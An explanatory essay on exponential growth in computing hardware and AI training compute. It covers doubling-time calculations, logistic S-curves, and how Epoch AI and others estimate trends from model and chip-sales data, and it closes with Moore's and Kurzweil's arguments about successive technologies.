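# Exponential growth in computing, and what it can show about the stage the field has reached

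## Doubling times, stocks, flows and S-curves

Computing hardware has grown exponentially for about sixty years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, plotted the number of components on chips made since 1959 on a logarithmic scale. The points formed a roughly straight line, with the number doubling every year. He predicted that this trend would continue until 1975, which it did, and then lengthened the doubling time to two years. Engineers later found similar trends in the speed of the fastest computers and in the computation a machine performs per unit of electricity. More recently, researchers have found them in the amount of computation developers use to train AI models.

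Some people read these long straight lines as proof that growth will continue, some as the lower part of a curve that is about to bend, and others as a sign that growth will soon end. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) describes the AI boom as a series of bets, backed by trillions of dollars, that exponential growth will continue.

Four views recur. Optimists about hardware expect computing to keep growing exponentially because companies move to a new technology when the old one nears its limits. Others hold that all such growth follows an S-curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post critical of this view, sums it up in the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". Toback (2026), in *The AI Bottle*, compares AI to bacteria filling a bottle and suggests that only a few doublings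 remain before saturation. On the supply side, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, argues that the leading developers cannot keep expanding their compute at the present pace for many more years unless the economy changes dramatically.

"Compute" here means an amount or a rate of computation. Amounts are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step on real numbers. Rates are measured in FLOP per second.

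All four views fit the same past data. They differ on whether there is a ceiling within reach, meaning a level that the growing quantity cannot exceed, and on how anyone would know.

### From growth factor to doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same number over equal periods of time. The number for one year is its growth factor, g. If it starts at x₀, after t years it is x₀ × gᵗ.

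Only exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but Axios explains the word more loosely, as "number keeps going up faster", which also describes many other kinds of growth. If the side of a square lengthens by one metre a year, its area goes from 1 to 4, 9 and 16 square metres. The increase is larger each year, but the yearly factor falls from 4 to 2.25 to 1.8, and each doubling takes longer than the last. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

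To find that time, set gᵀ equal to 2 and solve for T. Taking natural logarithms gives T = ln 2 / ln g in years, or in months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, those among the most compute-intensive at their release, grows 5× a year. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.609 and that of 2 is 0.693, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. The report estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year. The logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916, and the same calculation gives a doubling time of 9 months. Halving the growth factor here lengthens the doubling time by about three-quarters rather than doubling it.

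Inverting the formula gives the annual growth factor, g = 2^(12/T), where T is the doubling time in months. Moore's first doubling time of 12 months corresponds to a growth factor of 2, and his revised doubling time of 24 months corresponds to 1.41. Some sources express growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of g. Annual growth of 5× is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, and 2.5× is about 0.4.

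Two mistakes are common. The first is to call growth by a factor of 5 an increase of 500%. It is an increase of 400%, because the original amount counts as one of the five. The second is to estimate the doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage increase, a shortcut many people learn for interest rates, which works only for slow growth. At 5× a year it gives about two months, less than half the true figure of about five months.

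Faster growth means a shorter doubling time, so the upper bound on growth sets the lower bound on doubling time. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× per year for the growth of training compute, which converts to doubling times of 6.0 months at 4× and 4.6 months at 6×.

### Reading a logarithmic chart

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from one million to ten million. Exponential growth has the same ratio every year, so it appears as a straight line whose steepness depends only on g. The growing square bends downward on such a chart, and hyperbolic growth bends upward.

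A reader can find the doubling time from a graph by measuring how long the line takes to rise by a factor of ten and multiplying by 0.30, the base-10 logarithm of 2. A quantity that grows 5× a year takes about 17 months to grow tenfold, so its doubling time is 0.30 times 17, or a little over 5 months.

The logarithmic scale that makes these charts readable also makes large changes look small. A fall by half covers only about 3% of the height of a chart spanning ten powers of ten, so a severe slump looks minor. The axis has no zero and no natural top. If growth has a ceiling, it is a horizontal line somewhere above the data, and the analyst has to use other knowledge to place it.

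### Six quantities called "computing power"

Moore counted components, but later writers applied his name to trends in speed, cost and much else. "Computing power" can now mean any of at least six quantities, which do not necessarily grow at the same rate.

| Quantity | Typical unit | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Number per chip | Ratio |
| Performance per chip | FLOP per second, per chip | Ratio |
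| Price-performance | FLOP per second, per inflation-adjusted dollar | Ratio |
| Chips sold per quarter | H100-equivalents per quarter | Flow |
| Installed capacity | FLOP per second, or H100-equivalents | Stock |
| Training compute of one model | FLOP | Flow, added up over one training run |

A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, like the water in a tank, and a flow is an amount per unit of time, like the water coming through the tap. Installed capacity is a stock, even though its unit includes "per second", because it is the combined speed of all the AI chips that exist on a given day. It can be measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

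Training compute fits the distinction between stocks and flows less neatly. It can't be measured at a single moment, because it is the total number of operations a developer carries out over the weeks or months of a training run. It equals the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak the developer achieves, times the length of the run in seconds. Because these factors multiply, a developer who uses twice as many chips, each 1.6 times as fast, for 1.5 times as long, increases training compute 4.8-fold if the share of peak speed stays the same, even though the chips improved by only 60%.

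The ratios can also grow at different rates. In Epoch AI's comparison, Nvidia's recent GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price in constant dollars, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Performance per chip therefore doubled between seven and eight times, while price-performance doubled only about five times.

Definitions differ even within one row of the table. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses each chip's theoretical peak speed on 32-bit numbers and counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* also starts from peak specifications, but for 8-bit numbers. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, and a new generation may improve more in one format than in another, so two correct calculations of "chip performance" can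 produce different trends.

Stocks and flows cause the most trouble because each determines the other's future. A stock is the sum of past flows, minus whatever has worn out or been retired. If a flow grows by a constant factor for long enough, the stock eventually grows by the same factor. Until then, their growth rates can differ. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's stock of AI compute tripled while newly installed compute grew 2.7×. If installations grew 2.7× again the following year and no chips were retired, the stock would grow about 2.8×, close to the flow's growth rate.

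A stock keeps growing even when the flow into it is constant, but by a smaller factor each year. If a country has 100 units of capacity and adds 60 every year, its stock grows to 160, 220 and then 280, by factors of 1.6, 1.38 and 1.27. Flat spending on compute would therefore still enlarge the stock for years, as Epoch AI says.

Published figures sometimes mix up stocks and flows. One Epoch AI page, with estimates from January 2026, reports that "total available computing capacity" has grown about 3.3× a year, which describes a stock. According to the page's method section, however, Epoch AI fitted the trend to quarterly sales, which are a flow. An older Epoch AI series does track a stock, the cumulative computing power of Nvidia's chips, and puts its growth at 2.3× a year since 2019. Part of the gap between the two rates could come from comparing a flow with a stock, and many makers' chips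 with those of one maker, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that growth has sped up.

### The logistic curve

Exponential growth assumes that nothing gets in the way. The standard model of growth that does meet an obstacle is the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here x(t) is the size of the quantity at time t, K is the ceiling, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and r is the growth rate the quantity would have with no ceiling. This rate is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so if the quantity would grow 5× a year with no ceiling, r = 1.609. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half of K and grows fastest in absolute terms.

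Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the formula reduces to ordinary exponential growth. Long after t₀, the term shrinks towards zero and x settles at K. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − x/K), the unhindered rate times the unused share of the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99% of its unhindered rate. This falls to 90% at a tenth of the ceiling, 50% at half and 10% at nine-tenths.

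Growth on an S-curve slows late. A quantity that starts at 1% of its ceiling and would grow 5× a year if unhindered reaches about 5% of the ceiling after one year, 20% after two, 56% after three, 86% after four and 97% after five. The curve looks much like an exponential for the first two years, and most of the bend comes in the next two.

Real S-curves may be less regular than the logistic curve, which is symmetrical about its midpoint. The Gompertz curve, another common model, approaches its ceiling more slowly than it rises from its floor.

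The logistic model came into use for populations with limited resources, and it suits cases where K has a clear meaning. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an epidemic, in which total cases grow exponentially while nearly everyone is still susceptible, then more slowly as fewer people are left to infect. A forecaster who knows the size of the susceptible population can estimate the ceiling fairly well before the curve bends, but there is no comparable count for installed computing capacity.

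### Stopping, slowing and saturating

A drop in a growth rate can mean that growth has stopped, that it continues exponentially at a lower rate, or that it is saturating, which means slowing because the quantity is close to its ceiling. Commentators often describe all three as a flattening. The table gives yearly growth factors for an invented quantity in each case. The saturating column is the logistic example above.

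| Year | Growth stops | Growth slows | Growth saturates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

By the end of the five years, the quantity has grown 25-fold if growth stopped, about 390-fold if it slowed and 97-fold if it saturated. In year 3, slowing and saturating look almost alike. The growth factor has fallen to between 2.5 and 3 in both cases, and an observer cannot tell from this one drop whether a ceiling is near. The difference becomes clear only in years 4 and 5, when the factor holds steady if growth has slowed but keeps falling if it is saturating.

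Exponential growth in computing has stopped in some cases and slowed in others. Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, then levelled off near 3.5 billion because faster chips gave off more heat than designers could affordably remove. The number of transistors per chip kept rising, and manufacturers used them to put several processors on one chip. That growth had slowed earlier. Moore's 1975 revision lowered its annual growth factor from 2 to 1.41, and it remained exponential for decades. Sales of AI chips may also show slowing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The doubling time therefore rose from under five months to about nine, but the growth is still exponential.

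When growth stops, the cause matters as much as the shape of the curve. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the airspeed record, each generation of engine reached its limits and was replaced by a better one, until the last reached its physical limit at about 3,500 km/h and no government or company had enough reason to pay for a successor. A limit that remains for lack of funding can move if someone decides to spend more.

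A steady decline in the growth factor also does not prove that a ceiling exists. The stock of 100 units that gains 60 a year shows such a decline, and its curve bends on a logarithmic chart much as a saturating quantity's does. Its growth factor falls because the additions have stopped growing, not because the stock is nearing a limit. The stock will keep rising until retirements equal additions.

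A late-stage claim, that growth is within a few doublings of its ceiling, therefore needs a number for K in the same units as the growing quantity. If installed capacity is three doublings from its ceiling, the world already has one-eighth of all the AI computing capacity it can ever have.

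## How doubling times for AI chips and training runs are calculated

To calculate a doubling time for training compute, an analyst estimates how many operations each model took to train, decides which models to include, fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, checks whether the trend bends, and puts an uncertainty interval around the line's slope. Published doubling times for the years since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mostly because researchers chose different models and dates.

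### Counting the operations in a training run

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sets out two ways to estimate training compute. Where a paper described its model fully, they counted operations. A neural network makes a prediction by passing an example through its layers, which consists mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. Each such add-multiply is two FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the two together cost three times as much as the forward pass alone:

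training compute = add-multiplies per forward pass × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the data

One version of ResNet, an image-recognition network, needs 11.4 billion add-multiplies per image. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million images, going through the full set 128 times, which took about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The calculation is shorter for a language model. Each parameter (a number that training adjusts) takes part in about one add-multiply for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training compute is therefore proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and in FLOP it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

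Where a paper didn't give enough detail to count operations, Amodei and Hernandez worked from the number of chips and the length of the run, usually assuming that the chips ran at 33% of their peak speed. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. At 33% of peak, that comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and counting operations gives a figure about 7% lower. The two methods agree less well for a project in which software trained 12,800 networks in search of a good design. Counting operations gives 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for that project, and chip time gives 2.8 × 10²¹.

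Some entries required more guesswork. For one translation system, OpenAI multiplied the chip-time figure by about 32, because the production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the published one but went through it once instead of ten times. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

Errors of this size have a limited effect on the estimated doubling time. A threefold error is only 1.6 doublings in a series that covers 18, and errors in individual models partly cancel when there are many models. But an error that grows over time does not cancel. If developers doubled their real utilisation over five years while an analyst assumed 33% throughout, the analyst would miss one doubling and calculate a doubling time of 5.7 months instead of the true 5.2.

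Analysts must also decide which operations to count as training. Google DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used most of their training compute to generate data by simulating games. If those simulations are counted, both systems used far more training compute than any others of their time, and they have distorted trend lines ever since.

### Choosing the models

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024, shows how much the estimated trend depends on the sample. Epoch AI's database then held 333 compute estimates for "notable" models. A model counts as notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it has historical importance, or many people use it. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of several samples from this database.

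| Sample, up to May 2024 | Starts | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Unusually large for their time (older definition) | 2010 | 3.7× | 6.4 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

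The second and third rows are both meant to cover frontier models. Epoch AI's current rule includes a model if its training compute was among the ten largest when it came out. The older rule included models whose training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average, on a logarithmic scale, within a two-year window. Switching from the older rule to the current one raised the growth factor from 3.7 to 5.3. Changing the number of models on the running list made little difference, with growth between 5.15× and 5.44× for any number from 5 to 20.

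In 2017, language models were small compared with the largest AI systems, and developers scaled them up until they caught up with the frontier around 2020. Their training compute growth of 9.5× a year therefore includes a one-time catch-up. After that they grew at about 5× a year, so extending the faster rate would have overestimated later growth. A narrower sample of OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gives 10.9× a year, with a 90% interval from 4× to 63×.

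A list of the largest models also leaves out much important research. The original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, less than ResNet. OpenAI put it in a separate list of important results that needed little compute. A frontier trend therefore tracks the biggest training budgets. It cannot show when a developer chooses to train a smaller model, because models too small for the list are not in the data.

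### Fitting the line and testing for bends

The usual fit is a linear regression on the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is a model's training compute, t is its release date in years, and a and b are the values that minimize the sum of squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope b is growth in orders of magnitude per year, 10ᵇ is the yearly growth factor, and 12 × 0.301 / b is the doubling time in months. Minimizing squared distances gives models near either end of the period more influence on the slope than those in the middle.

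A straight line assumes one growth rate throughout. To test that assumption, Epoch AI compared it with three alternatives: a line that changes slope at some date, a line that jumps and changes slope, and a hyperbolic curve. Curves with more adjustable numbers always fit better, so Epoch AI scored them mainly by the Bayesian information criterion, which charges for each extra number:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

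n is the number of models, k is the number of adjustable numbers in the curve, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are if the curve is right. Lower scores are better, and by convention a gap of more than ten is very strong evidence for the curve with the lower score.

For all notable models, the straight line scored 1,352 and the line with a bend 1,358, so there was no reason to add a bend. For models among the ten largest at release, excluding the two AlphaGo systems, the bent line scored 21 points better. The hyperbolic curve did worst of the four. Frontier growth therefore slowed around 2018 but remained exponential, at 4.2× a year, with no sign of saturation. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers available, so developers could scale them up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP, where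 they needed large dedicated clusters.

The estimated growth rate after 2018 also depends on whether the fitted line may jump as well as bend, and on whether the AlphaGo systems are included. Without those systems, a line that can both bend and jump gives growth of 4.8× a year. Including them lowers the figures to 3.3× for a bend alone and about 4.4× for a bend with a jump. These rates correspond to doubling times between 5.3 and 6.9 months, from nearly the same models.

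Such tests detect old changes in growth rate more easily than recent ones. To avoid fitting noise, Epoch AI sensibly ignored any break with fewer than ten models on one side. If frontier growth slowed this year, the test could not detect the change until the list included ten models released after the slowdown.

The last step is the bootstrap, which estimates how much the slope depends on the particular models in the sample. The analyst draws models at random from the sample, returning each one before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the old, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. Epoch AI did this 1,000 times, refitted the line to each new sample, and reported the range that held the middle 90% of the slopes.

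Growth estimates based on short periods have wide ranges. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, the interval runs from 1.5× to 11.8× a year, or doubling times of 20 months to 3.4 months. Two years of data were not enough to distinguish a trend close to Moore's law from the fastest trend anyone had claimed for AI.

Long periods give narrow ranges, but these can also mislead. Epoch AI's current frontier rule gives a 90% interval of 4.9× to 5.7×, and its older rule gives 3.4× to 4.0×. The intervals do not overlap, although both come from the same database over the same years. A bootstrap measures how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of models under the same rule. It does not account for the choice of rule, errors that affect every estimate alike, or models whose developers disclosed nothing.

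### From 3.4 months to 5.2

Amodei and Hernandez fitted their trend to 15 systems released between 2012 and 2018. They chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and for which they could find enough information. They found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the doubling time OpenAI first published, which was 3.5 months. In 2019, other OpenAI researchers added older systems, aiming only for the right order of magnitude in their compute estimates. They found that compute doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012, close to Moore's law.

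Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. He added seven newer models and found that GPT-3, the largest of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. If the trend had continued, compute would have grown about 550-fold in the roughly 31 months between the two.

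Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems going back to 1952 and offered an explanation for both results. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterward for most systems. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few large companies began a separate trend of models that used about 100 times as much compute as the rest. Compute for these larger models doubled about every 10 months.

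On this account, OpenAI's trend line started among ordinary systems in 2012 and finished among the very large ones, so it mixed steady growth with a one-time jump. A rough calculation supports this. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, and a 100-fold jump accounts for nearly 7 of them. The remaining 11 or 12, spread over the same five years, give a doubling time of a little over 5 months, close to the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues measured for ordinary systems. Lyzhov's comparison started from AlphaGo Zero, just after the jump, so it measured a period in which the record had barely risen.

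The explanation depends on a judgement about which systems belong to the second, large-scale trend. Sevilla and colleagues say they sorted the systems by intuition, then justified the choice by how far each one stood above its neighbours. The large-scale trend had only 16 systems, with a doubling time between 8 and 17 months, and they warned that its slower growth might be noise. When they looked only at record-setting systems, they found no slowdown after 2015. Their doubling time for the earlier period is less sensitive, but it still changes from 21.3 months if the period ends in 2009 to 19.6 months if it ends in 2011.

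The training compute of later models suggested that the slowdown was mild. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. The large-scale trend of 2022 had implied growth of about 2.3× a year. Two years later, with a larger database and its new rule, Epoch AI put frontier growth since 2018 at 4.2× a year. It now described a single frontier whose growth had slowed, rather than the two parallel trends that Sevilla and colleagues had described.

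Epoch AI's current figure of 5× a year comes from another sample, language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest at the time. It therefore leaves out the rapid growth before 2018 and the pause between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. Another Epoch AI estimate, for AI models since 2010, is 4.4× a year. The two doubling times differ by only about half a month, which is good agreement for such different samples. Estimated doubling times have clustered between about five and six months since researchers began using samples of a hundred or more systems. The 2018 estimate of 3.4 months and the 2021 estimate of two years both came from a handful of very large models.

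### Doubling times from two models

A quick estimate needs only two models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and came out in May 2020. The AI company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute grew by a factor of about 1,670 in 62 months, and:

doubling time = 62 × ln 2 / ln 1,670 = 5.8 months

The result is close to that of Epoch AI's regression, but it depends heavily on the two dates used. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs. Its figure for AlphaGo Zero's compute is two-thirds of GPT-3's, which is consistent with Lyzhov's comparison.

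| Start | End | Months | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 34 | 6.1 | 5.6 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 62 | 10.7 | 5.8 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | December 2026, if Grok 4 still holds the record | 79 | 10.7 | 7.4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 93 | 11.3 | 8.2 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 31 | 0.6 | 53 months |

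Moving the start back from GPT-3 to AlphaGo Zero adds more than two months to the doubling time, because the longer period includes the pause before 2020. An error in the compute estimate has a smaller effect. The doubling time from GPT-3 would be 6.4 months if the true figure for Grok 4 were half Epoch AI's estimate, and 5.3 months if it were twice the estimate.

The third row shows how secrecy can lengthen the calculated doubling time. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. That entry may be out of date, since the same list gave the size of the largest AI data centre as 700,000 H100-equivalents, and by November Epoch AI knew of one with 1.5 million. If no larger run has come to light by December 2026, the calculation gives a doubling time of 7.4 months. Each further month without a known larger run adds about 0.09 months to the result, even if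 developers have completed larger runs without disclosing them.

The 7.4 months is therefore an upper bound on the true doubling time from GPT-3, because the largest run by that date is at least as large as Grok 4. The true doubling time could easily be shorter. At 5× a year, the record would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4, and the disclosure of one such run would bring the calculated doubling time back to 5.6 months.

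When secrecy leaves a regression with no new data points after July 2025, its slope stays the same, and a trend described as "since 2020" covers only 2020 to 2025. The regression therefore cannot show a slowdown that began after the last disclosure, whereas the two-point method shows a slowdown even if growth has continued.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch AI's index of capabilities in September 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, may well have taken more compute to train than Grok 4. But a newer, more capable model can also take less compute than an older one. Epoch AI has concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year.

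### From chip sales to a growth rate

Epoch AI uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press to infer how many chips of each type each maker sold. It then multiplies each number by that chip's speed relative to an H100. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025, with a 90% range of 461,000 to 638,000. Each B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they added nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

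The estimates for other makers are rougher. Epoch AI puts Huawei's older 910B chip at exactly 100,000 units in each of the first three quarters of 2024, and Amazon's Trainium2 at 125,000 in every quarter of that year. Epoch AI is fairly confident that Amazon shipped more than two million Trainium2 chips over 2024 and 2025, but the even spread looks like an assumption. Such entries help to measure the total but are little use for measuring growth from one quarter to the next.

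Epoch AI's January 2026 figure of 3.3× growth a year comes from fitting a line to the logarithm of quarterly sales since 2022. This growth rate means a doubling time of 7 months, with a 90% interval of 6 to 8 months. The interval is based on the standard error of the slope, without a bootstrap. This method normally treats the quarters as independent. They are unlikely to be, because one chip generation dominates sales for several quarters in a row, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval.

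The early data are also incomplete. Epoch AI had figures for Nvidia from the start of 2022 and for Google from the end of that year, but for Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. It judged the effect minimal because these three made up less than 10% of the total in early 2024. Its own estimates support that figure for all the chips sold up to then. In the first quarter of 2024 alone, however, the three account for about a quarter of the compute sold, roughly 230,000 of 925,000 H100-equivalents, so including them raises that quarter's sales by a third. If they had held the same share since 2022, growth over the whole period would be nearer 3× than 3.3×.

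The doubling time of 9 months that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 is based only on sales since 2024. Most of the change from the January estimate comes from this later starting date, rather than from a slowdown between January and October. The January estimates already showed sales growing nearly sixfold during 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, sales rose from 0.92 million to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, or 2.6× a year. Growth had therefore slowed by early 2024, but a line fitted to the whole period averaged the slower growth with the surge. Starting in 2024 also avoids the gap in the data, because all five makers are included from the beginning.

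Epoch AI reports some evidence that growth may have slowed further since then, but says that the evidence is not statistically significant and that any slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any sales of them in the quarter that ended in July.

The previous change of chip generation shows how such a lull arises. Compute sold is the number of chips times their speed, which rises sharply when buyers switch to a new design. In the January estimates, Nvidia's quarterly sales of compute grew about 20% a quarter in mid-2024. They grew 49% when its Blackwell generation arrived at the end of that year, then 37%, 12% and 25% in the next three quarters. Steady growth of 2.5× a year would be 26% every quarter. An unchanged trend might therefore produce two slow quarters before Rubin, but a real slowdown would begin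 the same way. There have been only about ten quarters since the start of 2024, so the test has little power to distinguish the two, and its failure to find a slowdown is weak evidence of steady growth.

Epoch AI later estimated that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from faster models. The January estimates put TPU sales a year earlier at about 0.8 million H100-equivalents. If the two figures are comparable, annual growth was 2.5×, the same as the trend for all chips, even though growth in the third quarter was much faster.

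*Data Insights* also shows how much the growth rate depends on the definition of a chip's "computing power". Over one year, capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6×, while capacity for running AI agents, which Epoch AI measures with a separate performance index, grew 4.6×. The first figure gives a doubling time of nearly 9 months and the second about 5.5. A doubling time for one quantity also may not apply to another with a similar name. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers also doubled every nine months, but this describes the largest individual machines, so its similarity to the rate for worldwide chip sales doesn't confirm either figure.

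## The view that computing keeps growing by changing technology

Optimists about hardware expect engineers to replace today's chips with new technologies, as they replaced earlier ones. Their evidence covers computing from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to current AI chips, and the best-known part is the growth described by Moore's law.

### Moore's two forecasts

Moore (1965) argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that, at any given time, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes faulty chips more common. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965, expected about 1,000 by 1970 and forecast 65,000 by 1975.

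Moore had little data. Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts four real points on the graph, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components in the years 1962 to 1965. A fifth point, for 1959, represents a single component rather than a circuit. Moore was therefore extending three observed doublings by another ten. But he also checked for obstacles. Manufacturers could already make components small enough to fit 250,000 on a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch, and the silicon wafers of the day were an inch or more across. He concluded that the forecast required engineering work but no new science.

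Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth into its causes. He estimated that the number of components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. The area of the largest chips had grown 20-fold, and finer lines fitted 32 times as many components into the same area, which together accounted for a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less space. Because little wasted space was left by 1975, he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

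His numbers support the revision. A 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling every 21 months, so larger chips and finer lines alone could keep growth close to the new rate. Moore had found a limit to one source of growth, in the same units as the growth itself, so he could predict that growth would slow and roughly by how much. He saw no limit close for the other two sources, so he had no reason to expect growth to stop.

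### One S-curve after another

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the wider version of the argument in *One Half an Argument*, an essay from about 2001. He describes the history of computing as a "cascade" of S-curves and names five successive technologies of the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, machines built from relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes without losing the vacuum. Kurzweil argues that the pressure to find a new technology rises as the limits of the current one become apparent.

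Successive S-curves add up to an exponential only if their ceilings rise by the right amount at the right intervals. If each technology has a ceiling M times as high as the last and takes over T years after it, then:

doubling time = T / log₂ M

By the usual reconstruction, computing speed rose by about 14 orders of magnitude over the twentieth century, which is about 46 doublings, or one every 2.2 years. If the five technologies shared the century equally, each lasted 20 years and raised the maximum speed about 600-fold. The straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore describes the sequence of these limits, and the physics of one technology does not determine how high the next limit will be or when it will arrive.

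For computing to stay on its exponential trend, a successor technology must arrive in time, start at a comparable level and have a higher ceiling. Suppose that computing doubles every two years. If the successor comes ten years late, computing misses five doublings, and even if growth then resumes at the old rate, computing stays at 1/32 of its old trend. A successor that starts at 1% of the incumbent's level needs 6.6 doublings, or 13 years, to match an incumbent that has stalled, and someone has to pay for it during those years, while it is the worse choice. If the incumbent is still growing at the same rate, the successor never catches up. A successor whose ceiling is only four times as high as the incumbent's provides two doublings, or about four years of growth.

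Alternatives to conventional computers have often failed because they started behind. Brooks, a roboticist, gives the examples of the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, which grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, and Japan's fifth-generation computer project. All three organised computation in new ways. But conventional machines kept doubling in speed, and software on them could soon imitate the new designs better than the special hardware could run them. Graphics chips survived because demand for better video, especially for games, gave them their own market. AI researchers could then adopt a technology that other customers had already paid for.

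When a technology reaches a limit, people search harder for a successor, but, as with the airspeed record, there may be nothing better to find or nobody willing to pay for it. Kurzweil accepts that transport is at the top of an S-curve. He says there is little pressure for a new way of moving people because communication technology now meets much of the need for travel. That may be right, but this kind of explanation makes the theory hard to test, since its defenders can attribute any missing successor to a lack of pressure after the fact.

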